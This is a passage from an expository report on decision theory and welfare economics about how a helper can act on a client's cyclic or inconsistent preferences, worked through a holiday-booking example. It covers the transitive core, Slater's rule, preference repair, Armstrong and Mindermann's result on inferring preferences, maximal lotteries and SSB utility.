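A helper who knows only the client's preferences between pairs can use a different test. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, keeps a comparison only if it fits the person's comparisons with every third option. X ranks at least as high as Y in the *transitive core* if three conditions hold:

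- She ranks X at least as high as Y.
- Whenever she ranks a third option at least as high as X, she also ranks it at least as high as Y.
- Whenever she ranks Y at least as high as a third option, she also ranks X at least as high as that option.

X ranks strictly above Y if the conditions hold for X over Y but not for Y over X. The ranking may be incomplete, but it is always transitive, because if the conditions hold for X over Y and for Y over Z, they also hold for X over Z.

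In the holiday example, the client prefers the Alps to the beach, but this preference fails the test because she prefers the city to the Alps and not to the beach. Her preference for the beach over the city fails because of the Alps, and her preference for the city over the Alps fails because of the beach. Her preference for the Alps over home passes, because the only option she likes better than the Alps is the city, which she also prefers to home, and she doesn't prefer home to any other option. Her preferences for the beach and the city over home pass for the same reasons. So the transitive core ranks the Alps, the beach and the city above home and leaves them unranked among themselves.

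Nishimura shows that the transitive core is the only rule that meets six conditions on how a helper should infer what is better for someone. The helper must not credit the person with a ranking she didn't express, and must keep every preference that belongs to no cycle. The options' names must not affect the result, and reversing all her preferences must reverse it. If the helper keeps a comparison on a long list of options, the helper must also keep it when the list gets shorter. And if the helper keeps a comparison between two options when each third option is added separately, the helper must keep it on the whole list.

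Under these conditions, the helper can't act on any preference in a cycle of three strict preferences. If he kept A over B, he would also have to keep B over C and C over A, because renaming the holidays turns each of these preferences into the next. His conclusions would form a cycle. He also can't conclude the reverse of any of them, because she never expressed it.

When the client has a strict preference about every pair, one option ranks strictly above another in the transitive core exactly when it covers the other. The two tests can differ when she is indifferent between some options, as with the 1,000 cups of coffee. Suppose the drinker can taste a difference of 50 grains of sugar but no less. She is indifferent between the cups with 10 and 11 grains, but she prefers the cup with 10 to the one with 60 and can't tell the cup with 11 from the one with 60. The transitive core therefore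 ranks 10 above 11, and similar comparisons put all the cups in order from least sugar to most. All the cups with fewer than 50 grains are maximal, so a helper who looked only for a maximal option could give her the one with 49.

### How much remains unranked

To compare the two criteria, Nishimura assumes that a person with cyclic preferences is willing to choose any option in a menu's top cycle. In the holiday example, both criteria then rank every holiday above home and leave the three holidays unranked. They differ for the client who would rather stay at home than visit the city. Her top cycle contains all four options, so she might choose any of them from the full menu, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks none above another. The transitive core still ranks the beach above home, because the beach covers it. Nishimura finds that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks nothing under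 several standard models of cyclic preferences, including those for barely noticeable differences and for regret.

The transitive core can also discard many comparisons. Suppose a client has a consistent ranking of ten holidays but answers one of the 45 pairwise questions wrongly, putting the worst holiday above the best. The transitive core keeps only 28 of the 45 comparisons, all among the eight holidays in the middle. It leaves the best and the worst unranked against everything else, so a helper who relied on it could defend booking the worst. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can do worse or better, depending on what she chooses from longer menus. If she might choose any member of a menu's top cycle, it ranks nothing. If she makes the mistake only when offered just those two holidays, it loses a single comparison and correctly identifies the best holiday on the full list.

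Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion typically ranks few options, and fewer as the helper observes more choices. This happens because a new observation can add a conflict but never remove one.

Real choices seem to conflict less than this objection suggests. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied both criteria to standard data sets from the laboratory and the field and found little ambiguity, for most individuals, about which option to select from each menu. Ambiguity was closely related to the number of direct cycles, in which a person has chosen each of two options when the other was available, and to the share of her cycles that were direct. This is good evidence that the criteria usually give a helper enough to act on. It doesn't show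 that the criteria recommend what is best for the person, since someone who makes the same mistake every time never makes conflicting choices.

### Deciding which choices to ignore

A single careless choice can stop this method from ranking two options, even when nobody doubts which is better. If the client once ticked "stay at home" because she misread a form that also offered the three holidays, no holiday counts as unambiguously better for her than staying at home.

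Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the helper exclude choices in which the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to the UK who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. These pedestrians don't want to be hit by a car, so a helper should go by what they do when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a *mistake* if there is reason to suspect that the person misunderstood her options when she made it, and if it conflicts with choices she made when there was no such reason. Evidence of a misunderstanding might be a test of what she knew, her own statement that she overlooked something, or a brain scan.

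Excluding choices never reduces the number of pairs that the criterion ranks, but it can bring the cycle back. Suppose the agent decides that comparing three holidays at once is too confusing and ignores what the client chose from the full menu. He is left with her choices from the three pairs, which form a cycle. The proof that the relation can't cycle requires at least one choice from every finite menu to remain in the evidence.

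The agent might instead follow whichever choice she makes more often. Bernheim and Rangel reply that there is no single way to count, and that people may decide best in unusual circumstances, for instance when someone has explained the options properly. He could also ask her which of her conflicting choices should count. But her answer is another choice made in particular circumstances, and he would need a reason to trust it more than the others. Asking her whether to trust that answer would raise the same problem.

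### Modelling how the choices arose

To exclude a choice, the helper needs some idea of how people go wrong. Several economists think he should state this as a model of how a person gets from what she wants to what she does. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti argue that a policy maker who sees people choose inconsistently should use such a model, though they acknowledge that this approach has its own problems. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, borrows their phrase for what is needed, a "way to disrespect choice". In *Categorize then choose*, Manzini and Mariotti develop a model in which people sort the options into categories before choosing. The model rules out certain patterns of reversal, so a helper can test it against people's actual choices.

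Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person has one true ranking, which irrelevant circumstances distort. In one of their examples, a voter ranks three parties differently on two occasions. The holiday cycle could arise in the same way. Suppose the client ranks the holidays Alps, beach, city in one conversation and beach, city, Alps in another. An agent who noted Alps over beach in the first, city over Alps in the second, and beach over city in either would end up with the cycle. Only beach over city holds in both conversations, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks only that pair.

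Rubinstein and Salant's model of small errors gives him a complete ranking. In the model, two options can swap places only if they are neighbours in her true ranking. In the first conversation, the city comes two places below the Alps, so the Alps must be above the city in her true ranking. In the second, the Alps come two places below the beach, so the beach must be above the Alps. Her true ranking is therefore beach, Alps, city, although this contradicts two of the three preferences in her cycle.

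Another of their models, *satisficing*, leads to a different answer. In this model, a person goes through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Suppose the agent's brochure always lists the Alps, then the beach, then the city, and her standards vary from day to day. If her choices on the second day follow the ranking beach, city, Alps, she passes over the Alps even though they are listed first. The Alps can't have been good enough that day, so the beach and the city must both be better. On the first day her standards were lower and all three holidays met them.

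Both models fit everything the agent has observed. The beach ranks above the Alps in both, but the order of the Alps and the city differs. Rubinstein and Salant would have him keep every ranking that fits at least one model he can't reject. He would then learn that the beach is better than the Alps, which he couldn't learn from the choices that never conflict. A third plausible model could still overturn that conclusion.

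A model can even imply that a person prefers the option she consistently ranks lower. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone ranks four options W, X, Y, Z on one occasion and Z, X, Y, W on another. Suppose that whenever she reverses two options in her true ranking, she reverses the whole stretch from one to the other. Her true ranking can't be W, X, Y, Z, because on the second occasion she put Z above X and would therefore have put Y above X too. The only rankings that fit are W, Y, X, Z and Z, Y, X, W. Both have Y above X, although she put X above Y on each occasion.

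Bernheim and Rangel would reject that conclusion, because they require every judgment about a person's welfare to be consistent with all her unambiguous choices. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents their approach as a way to avoid "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's goals and how these relate to their choices. The example supports this complaint about assumptions, since only the assumption about her errors favours Y over X.

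Yet Bernheim and Rangel also need a theory of error, though a less ambitious one. The helper has to know when someone misunderstood her options, but not what she would have wanted otherwise. He can still go wrong if he misses a misunderstanding. Nishimura points out that when a person overlooks some of her options, both the transitive core and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can rank a worse option above a better one. Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis* that researchers increasingly model both what is good for people and what leads them to choose unwisely.

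How much a model can help depends on whether a true ranking exists. Nishimura (2018), the published version of the paper on the transitive core, also assumes that one exists and that mistakes have hidden it. This is plausible for a client who gave different answers on different days. But the holiday client holds all her preferences at once, and she may understand the Alps, the beach and the city well. If she does, the agent has no mistake to exclude and no hidden ranking to recover.

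## Repairing the preferences into a consistent ranking

The holiday client holds all six of her preferences sincerely, but other people may produce a cycle just by answering a question carelessly. In that case, the helper can repair the preferences, changing them as little as possible, and act on the resulting ranking.

The case for repair is strongest when a single wrong answer makes an otherwise consistent set inconsistent. The client discussed earlier ranks ten holidays consistently but answers one of the 45 pairwise questions wrongly, putting the worst holiday above the best. Her mistake creates eight cycles of three holidays, and the wrong answer is the only one that belongs to all eight. Reversing it recovers her whole ranking, while reversing any other single answer leaves a cycle. The agent can therefore find the mistake by looking for the smallest change that removes every cycle,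 without knowing anything about the holidays.

Mistakes also produce cycles easily. If a client has a true ranking of three holidays and gets each of the three comparisons wrong 10% of the time, her answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. The report later covers experiments that test how many real cycles come from such mistakes.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an online post by niplav, gives a practical reason for repair. An AI assistant might notice that a gambling addict who otherwise cares about money has a cyclic preference that makes them lose it predictably at the casino, and might want to correct that preference before acting on it. But the assistant would know which preference to correct only because it knew the gambler cared about money, and a helper often lacks that kind of knowledge.

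### Reversing as few preferences as possible

The best-known method of repair, proposed by Patrick Slater in 1961, is to choose the ranking that reverses the fewest of the person's pairwise preferences. We can justify this rule as a way of finding her true ranking. Suppose she has one and answers each question wrongly with the same probability e, independently of the others. If a ranking disagrees with k of her m answers, the probability that someone with that true ranking would give those answers is eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Each further disagreement multiplies this by e/(1 − e), which is less than 1 as long as she is right more often than wrong. The ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore makes her answers most probable.

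Slater's rule can choose an option when the top cycle contains several. The client who would rather stay at home than visit the city had all four options in her top cycle. Her preferences contain three cycles, and her preference for the city over the Alps is the only one that belongs to all three. The agent can therefore remove every cycle by reversing that one preference. This gives the ranking Alps, beach, home, city, which is closer to her preferences than any other ranking, so he books the Alps.

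The rule also agrees with the covering test. If X covers Y, every nearest ranking puts X above Y. If a ranking put Y higher, swapping the two would honour her preference for X over Y and lose nothing in the comparisons with options ranked between them, because X beats everything that Y beats. The swapped ranking would be nearer to her preferences, so the original couldn't have been a nearest ranking.

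Finding the nearest ranking is harder on a long list. The agent must find a *minimum feedback arc set*, the smallest set of arrows that he can remove to leave no cycle. He can then order the options so that all the remaining arrows point down the list. The arrows he removed must all point up, because he could have kept any that pointed down. Reversing them instead of removing them therefore gives a consistent ranking.

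Computer scientists have proved that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every long list, and most of them think none exists. Twelve options already have 479 million possible rankings. A travel agent with a computer can still solve it exactly for a dozen holidays, but an assistant repairing someone's preferences over thousands of options would have to settle for an approximation.

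### When several rankings are equally near

Slater's rule doesn't help the original holiday client, since three rankings tie as nearest and each puts a different holiday first. Assuming that she has made a mistake doesn't break the tie. Suppose she has a true ranking of the three holidays, the agent initially considers all six possible rankings equally likely, and she errs 10% of the time. Given her answers, each of the three nearest rankings then has a probability of 30%, and the other three share the remaining 10%, so each holiday has a one in three chance of being her true favourite.

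If the agent picks one of the nearest rankings at random, he is choosing the holiday at random, because the repair establishes only that home comes last. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves more generally that if a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, every nearest ranking keeps that group on top.

Gaps in a person's preferences can also create ties. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav proposes a method that can add arrows as well as delete them, and counts the changes. If someone prefers a to b and can't compare either with c, three rankings are equally close to their preferences, with c at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Whichever one the helper picks, he fills gaps without overruling any of the person's preferences.

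The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a helper can fill the gaps in a person's weak preferences to get a complete and transitive ranking, without overruling any of them, if and only if no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view about A and C, meets this condition. If she is instead indifferent between A and C, she fails it, because the loop from A to B to C and back to A contains two strict preferences. A helper can still find her a maximal option, but he can't give her a complete ranking without changing one of her stated preferences.

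The longer post counts the nearest rankings for every pattern of arrows among up to five options, and for random samples of patterns among six and seven options.

| Options | Average number of nearest rankings | Patterns with only one nearest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each new option. niplav conjectures that it grows without limit but could not prove it.

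These figures overstate the problem for a client who has answered every question. Most of the patterns have gaps, or pairs in which each option ranks above the other, and both create ties. If we count only patterns with one strict preference for every pair, 75% have a single nearest ranking, with either three or four options. A client with several separate cycles can still have many tied rankings. If nine holidays fall into three cycles of three, ranked one above another, there are 27 nearest rankings, because the agent can repair each cycle in three ways. But the agent needs to repair only the top cycle to make a booking.

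HodgeRank, which the post also examines, avoids choosing between the three rankings by letting options tie. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the arrows as closely as possible by least squares. It is quick to compute, and it gives the same result as counting wins when the client has compared every pair. The Alps, the beach and the city get equal scores, with home below them. The agent may then book any of the three, as he could before the repair, but he has also replaced three definite preferences with an indifference the client doesn't feel.

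More evidence can sometimes break the tie. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's *swaps index* (2015) extends the idea of a nearest ranking to choices among more than two options. For each choice, the helper counts how many available options a proposed ranking places above the one the person chose. He then adds up these counts, giving more weight to choices he observed more often, and keeps the ranking with the lowest total. When the person chooses only between pairs and the helper has seen each pair once, this method is the same as Slater's rule.

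For the client who chose the Alps from the full menu of three holidays but whose choices from pairs formed a cycle, the ranking Alps, beach, city scores one. It conflicts only with her choice of the city over the Alps. The ranking city, Alps, beach scores two. The ranking beach, city, Alps scores three, and two of those points come from her choice from the full menu, because it places both other holidays above the Alps. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion left the Alps and the city unranked. The swaps index ranks the Alps higher, but only by treating her choice of the city as less informative about her welfare than her other three choices, which is the kind of judgment Bernheim and Rangel wanted to avoid.

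### Asking each question several times

Slater's rule treats every preference as equally important, although the client may be sure of some and not of others. In *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) developed a method that takes these differences in certainty into account. They wanted to help patients with cancer of the larynx choose between radiotherapy and surgery, which meant weighing how long they might live against how well they would be able to speak.

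With this method, a person answers a question about each pair an odd number of times, usually three or five. The method assumes that her true preferences contain no cycle and that the more consistently she gives an answer, the more likely it is to be true. Preferences that she gives every time, which Maas and colleagues call *stable*, take priority over all others. If she answers truly 70% of the time, three identical answers are about 13 times as likely to match her true preference as to contradict it, and five identical answers about 69 times as likely.

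The helper then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the stable preferences. If they contain a cycle, stop.
2. Add every preference that follows from them by transitivity.
3. Take the most consistent of the remaining majority preferences on a pair that is still open, and add it along with everything that now follows by transitivity.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pair has an order.

If several preferences are equally consistent in step 3, the helper starts with the options that already rank above the most others. The method never reverses a stable preference, and it overrules a weaker one only when stronger ones imply the opposite. It is also fast, since the number of steps grows at most with the fourth power of the number of options. Maas and colleagues say that people can do it by hand with 15 options.

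One of their examples has the same pattern as the client who would rather stay at home than visit the city. Suppose the agent asks the client about each pair three times.

| Majority preference | Times she gives it |
|---|---|
| Alps over beach | 2 of 3 |
| Alps over home | 2 of 3 |
| City over Alps | 3 of 3 |
| Beach over home | 3 of 3 |
| Beach over city | 3 of 3 |
| Home over city | 3 of 3 |

Slater's rule still gives Alps, beach, home, city, which reverses her preference for the city over the Alps even though she chose the city every time. Maas and colleagues start from her stable preferences, which put the beach above home, home above the city, and the city above the Alps. By transitivity, the beach and home must also rank above the Alps, so the ranking is beach, home, city, Alps. This ranking reverses two majority preferences instead of one, but it contradicts only four of her 18 answers,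 while Slater's contradicts five.

The method can also give a strong preference too much power. Maas and colleagues describe a case with 101 options and 11 rounds of questions. The person ranks 100 of the options in the same order every time. She chooses the remaining option, w, over the best of these in seven rounds, and she chooses each of the other 99 over w in six. The method handles the seven-round preference first and puts w above the best option. Transitivity then puts w above the other 99. Maas and colleagues admit that w seems to belong at the bottom. They kept the method simple because a better one would need a judgment about how many weak preferences outweigh a strong one.

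Maas and colleagues had tried the questions on nine patients, one of whom stopped after the first round. Of the other eight, five gave consistent answers, including three who always put one consideration first. The researchers judged the answers of one of the remaining three too inconsistent to use. For another, the majority preferences linked 12 outcomes in a single group of cycles, and the method produced a ranking that reversed four of the 66 preferences, the fewest possible. The last patient's answers also needed four reversals.

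Maas and colleagues then simulated people who had a consistent true ranking but chose with some randomness, especially between options close in value. With five options and three rounds, the method found one of Slater's nearest rankings in 97% of cases. With 15 options, it did so in about half. These figures measure how often the two methods agree, not how often either recovers the true ranking. Agreement with Slater's rule is an odd test here, because Maas and colleagues recommend their method partly for departing from that rule.

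The method stops when the stable preferences form a cycle, because the cycle may be genuine. If a person errs 20% of the time on a question and her errors are independent, she has less than a 1% chance of giving the same wrong answer three times in a row. The recommended next step is to look at the answers again, and perhaps to give up the assumption that her true preferences are consistent. If the holiday client gives the same six answers every time, the method gives her agent no ranking.

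The simulation also shows that stable cycles can appear even when a person has a consistent underlying ranking. All the simulated people had such a ranking, but with 15 options and three rounds, 10% of them had stable cycles. With five rounds, the figure fell to 1%. An agent who finds a stable cycle on a long list should therefore repeat the questions before concluding that it is real.

### Deleting general statements

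People often state general rules, such as preferring to go on holiday in September rather than June, instead of comparing particular holidays. One rule can imply many comparisons, and several rules can imply the same one. *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) repairs inconsistent preferences of this kind by deleting whole rules. It deals with conflicts that arise from combining several agents' preferences, such as those of residents and business travellers who disagree about where to build an airport, but the same method would work for one person whose own rules conflict.

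Their main example has five statements about two features. We can restate it as a family choosing between a hotel and an apartment, in June or in September:

1. A hotel in either month is better than an apartment in either month.
2. In June, a hotel is better than an apartment.
3. If we take an apartment, June is better than September.
4. September is better than June, for the same kind of lodging.
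5. An apartment is better than a hotel, in the same month.

Statements 3 and 4 contradict each other about apartments, so the family must delete one of them. Statement 5 contradicts both 1 and 2 about June, so the family must delete either 5 or both 1 and 2. The smallest repair is therefore to delete statement 5 and either 3 or 4. If the family deletes 3 and 5, the ranking is hotel in September, hotel in June, apartment in September, apartment in June. If it deletes 4 and 5, both hotel options come first, but neither is ranked above the other.

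Rauer and colleagues also consider a second aim, losing as few comparisons between outcomes as possible. Statement 3 produces one comparison, while statements 4 and 5 produce two each. Deleting 3 and 5 therefore loses three comparisons and deleting 4 and 5 loses four, so the second aim breaks the tie in favor of the first option.

A minimum feedback arc set could give a different result. After deleting statement 5, the family could drop the preference for September over June for apartments and keep it for hotels. That also removes every cycle and loses only three comparisons, but it keeps half of statement 4, which nobody stated on its own. Rauer and colleagues reject such repairs because the result no longer corresponds to any set of the original statements. A single client, however, might have meant that she prefers September only if she stays in a hotel, and Rauer and colleagues plan to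 study repairs that alter statements instead of deleting them.

Both of their problems are NP-complete, so they are about as hard as Slater's. Rauer and colleagues tested an exact method on randomly generated preferences, combining those of three agents at a time. With nine two-valued features, the method had to delete about a third of roughly 470 statements and took under 90 seconds. They tested two kinds of statement. Deleting the fewest statements lost, on average, 6% more comparisons than necessary for the simpler kind and 30% more for the other. Minimising lost comparisons instead meant deleting about 60% more statements. Deleting the fewest statements therefore seems a reasonable default, but real people's rules are not random, and a family may care much more about one rule than about several others.

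### Gambles

None of these methods repairs inconsistent preferences over lotteries, such as a booking in the Alps that may not have snow. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tries two ways to represent them. One gives each arrow between sure outcomes a number for the strength of the preference, and HodgeRank turns these numbers into a utility function. But this can't represent someone who prefers X to Y when both are certain, but prefers a lottery with a larger chance of Y to one with a larger chance of X. The arrow between X and Y would need a positive number for the first preference and a negative one for the second.

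The other way is to list her preference between every pair of lotteries. This can represent any inconsistency, but there are infinitely many lotteries, and niplav found no method for repairing such a list. niplav (2023) adds that expected utility was a convenient standard of consistency and might not be the right one. A helper may also have little reason to repair some inconsistent preferences, such as those behind the choices Allais described, because he can satisfy them as they are.

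### Telling mistakes from preferences

Every repair assumes something about how people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into her behaviour, p(R). An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both p and R.

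For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof only needs a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that several absurd explanations of a person's behavior are very simple, so we can't rule them out for being complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The person might want nothing and act from habit, or she might want only to do exactly what she does. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse of what we thought and always plans to get the reverse of what she wants. Turning one into the other takes just two minus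 signs, so the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify all of a person's biases in detail. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what makes a language reasonable.

Slater's rule makes sense for the holiday client if she is right more often than wrong. If she were wrong more often, the same calculation would lead the agent to choose the ranking that disagrees with most of her answers and leave her at home.

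Nobody would believe that about her. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often judge one another's preferences and mistakes in similar ways. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these from observing behaviour alone. A helper can use such assumptions too. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers what impatient or misinformed people want. They specified the possible biases in advance, and the program's estimates were close to those of human judges.

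The result therefore means that an agent can't defend a repair just by saying that it fits the client's answers best, though it doesn't show that repair is hopeless. He can easily use shared assumptions to rule out the idea that she secretly wants to stay at home, but he can't use them to rank the Alps, the beach and the city, because it is equally plausible that she made a mistake about any of the three pairs.

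### The inner rational agent

Some economists doubt that there is a true ranking to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that economists who do this picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains how the shell distorts the person's choices, but these economists assume, without explaining why, that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

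In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they decided late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Again, requiring consistency isn't enough to determine whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

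Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If two energy companies sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive one has presumably made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. Similarly, the client who put the worst of ten holidays above the best gave 44 other answers against which the odd one can be judged. The holiday client's cycle comes with neither an objective ranking nor other answers to judge it by.

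The philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended this way of reconstructing preferences. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questions three parts of the criticism: that the reconstructed preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

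A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to keep the reconstruction without assuming an inner agent. It argues that economists need only structural rationality, usually understood as whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. The travel agent could then present a repaired ranking as a coherent set of preferences close to the client's own, without claiming that a hidden part of her already held it.

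This seems to answer the charge about psychology, but it gives up the argument that made Slater's rule attractive. If there is no true ranking, the nearest one can't be the most likely to be true, and the agent needs another reason to think that a small change is better for her than a large one. He can say that a small change respects more of what she told him. But for the holiday client, three rankings respect equally many of her preferences, and all three are consistent. If she saw all three and endorsed one, her endorsement would be a better reason to follow it than any count of reversals.

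## Choosing inside the cycle by strength of preference or by lot

Repair treats at least one of the client's preferences as a mistake, but she may not have made one. In *Preference Structures and Their Numerical Representations* (1996), the mathematician Peter Fishburn says that reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that decision theorists have no good reason to be averse to such preferences. If Fishburn is right, the agent should leave the client's preferences among the Alps, the beach and the city as they are. But he still has to book something, so he needs a rule for choosing among options that each lose to another.

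### Counting wins

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest *Copeland score*, the number of other options the client ranks below it. In the holiday example, this gives the same three-way tie as counting overridden preferences, because booking a holiday overrides one preference for each holiday the client prefers to it.

The score is more useful for the client who would rather stay at home than visit the city. The Alps and the beach each beat two options, while the city and home each beat one. The agent can therefore drop both home and the city, whereas the covering test let him drop only home.

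### The smallest worst defeat

Copeland scores don't reflect how strong each of the client's preferences is. Suppose she prefers the Alps to the beach by 3, the beach to the city by 2, and the city to the Alps by 1. The unit is arbitrary, so these numbers mean only that the first preference is three times as strong as the third, and the second is twice as strong as the third.

The agent can now choose the option for which the strongest preference against it is weakest. The Alps lose to the city by 1, the city loses to the beach by 2, and the beach loses to the Alps by 3. The preference against the Alps is the weakest, so he books the Alps.

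He would get the same result by reversing her weakest preference, the city over the Alps, which leaves the ranking Alps, beach, city. The strengths of her preferences break the three-way tie that stopped Slater's rule. But the agent doesn't have to call her preference for the city a mistake, because he overrides it only on the grounds that it matters least to her.

The rule can choose badly when the menu includes options outside the cycle. Suppose the client's preferences among the three holidays all have strength 3, but she prefers each of them to staying at home by only 1. Staying at home then has the smallest worst defeat, so the agent would choose it for her, even though she ranks it last. He can avoid this by first discarding everything outside the top cycle.

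### The maximal lottery

The agent could also leave the choice to chance. A *maximal lottery* is a lottery over the options such that the client prefers no other option or lottery to it on balance. To test a lottery, the agent compares it with a sure option. For each holiday the lottery might yield, he multiplies the holiday's probability by the strength of her preference for the sure option over that holiday, counting a preference the other way as negative. He then adds up the results.

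Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the Alps, the beach and the city. The balance in favour of switching from the lottery to the Alps for certain is 3b − c. For the beach it is 2c − 3a, and for the city a − 2b. In a maximal lottery none of these is above zero, so c is at least 3b, 3b is at least 1.5a, and 1.5a is at least c. This chain begins and ends with c, so all three quantities must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the Alps get 1/3, the beach 1/6 and the city 1/2.

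| Sure option she could have instead | Against the Alps (1/3) | Against the beach (1/6) | Against the city (1/2) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 0 | +3 × 1/6 | −1 × 1/2 | 0 |
| Beach | −3 × 1/3 | 0 | +2 × 1/2 | 0 |
| City | +1 × 1/3 | −2 × 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

On balance, she prefers none of the three options to the lottery, and she likes home less than anything the lottery could yield. The balance for any other lottery is an average of the balances for the options it could yield, so she doesn't prefer any other lottery to this one either.

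A maximal lottery exists for every finite list of options. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) explains why by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option the client prefers wins points from the other equal to the strength of her preference. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that such a game always has a lottery over the options that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does, and this lottery is maximal.

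The lottery makes the city the most likely choice, whereas the smallest-worst-defeat rule chose the Alps. That rule depends only on the client's strongest preference for another holiday over each one. The lottery must leave her with no reason to prefer any particular holiday to the draw. Because the Alps beat the beach by 3 and lose to the city by only 1, the city must be three times as likely as the beach to leave her with no reason to prefer the Alps. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two.

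The rules sometimes favor the same option. In Brandt's example, a beats b by 1, b beats c by 1/3, and c beats a by 2/3. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so c is the most likely choice, and c also has the smallest worst defeat.

The lottery can make an option less likely when the client's preference for it grows stronger. Suppose she tells the agent that she prefers the Alps to the beach by 30, not 3. The probability of the Alps falls from 33% to 6%, and the city's rises from 50% to 91%. Brandt lists a weaker guarantee, that strengthening her preference for one option over another never makes the first less likely relative to the second. That holds here, since the Alps remain twice as likely as the beach, but a client who has just expressed a stronger preference for the Alps would reasonably expect their probability not to fall.

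### A utility for each pair

The agent's test assumes that strengths of preference combine in a particular way when the options are lotteries. Fishburn's *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*, or SSB utility, makes this assumption precise. Fishburn credits the first description of it to Germain Kreweras in 1961. Expected utility theory gives each option a number, whereas SSB utility gives a number φ(X, Y) to each pair. The person prefers X to Y when φ(X, Y) is positive and is indifferent when it is zero. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). "Bilinear" means that for two lotteries p and q, φ(p, q) is the average of φ(X, Y) when X is drawn from p and Y independently from q:

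φ(p, q) = Σ p(X) q(Y) φ(X, Y), summed over all pairs of options.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y) for some utility function u. The values of φ around any loop then add up to zero, whereas the client's add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that a person's preferences over lotteries have an SSB utility if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

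- Continuity: a small enough change in either lottery does not overturn a strict preference.
- Convexity: if she prefers both p and q to r, she prefers every mixture of p and q to r, and the same holds for lotteries she likes less than r, or at least as much, or at most as much.
- Symmetry: a technical condition on when she is indifferent between mixtures, which makes her preference for p over q exactly as strong as her preference against q when p is the alternative.

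SSB utility keeps two of the four axioms of expected utility, completeness and continuity. It drops transitivity and replaces independence with a weaker axiom, convexity.

Independence fails in the holiday example. The client prefers the Alps to the beach. If independence held, she would also prefer a first gamble, with a 1/3 chance of the Alps and a 2/3 chance of the city, to a second, with a 1/3 chance of the beach and a 2/3 chance of the city. But φ is 3/9 − 2/9 − 4/9 = −1/3, so she prefers the second. The two draws are statistically independent, so the first gamble might yield the Alps when the second yields the city, or the city when the second yields the beach. She prefers the second gamble's result in both cases, and together they outweigh the case in which the first yields the Alps and the second the beach.

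Fishburn could not have kept independence in full and still guaranteed a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt's version of the axiom preserves strict preferences too. Every lottery over the three holidays gives at least one holiday a positive probability. If the agent moves that probability to the holiday the client prefers to that one, then by independence the client prefers the new lottery. So a client who has the cycle and satisfies independence has no maximal lottery, just as she has no maximal holiday.

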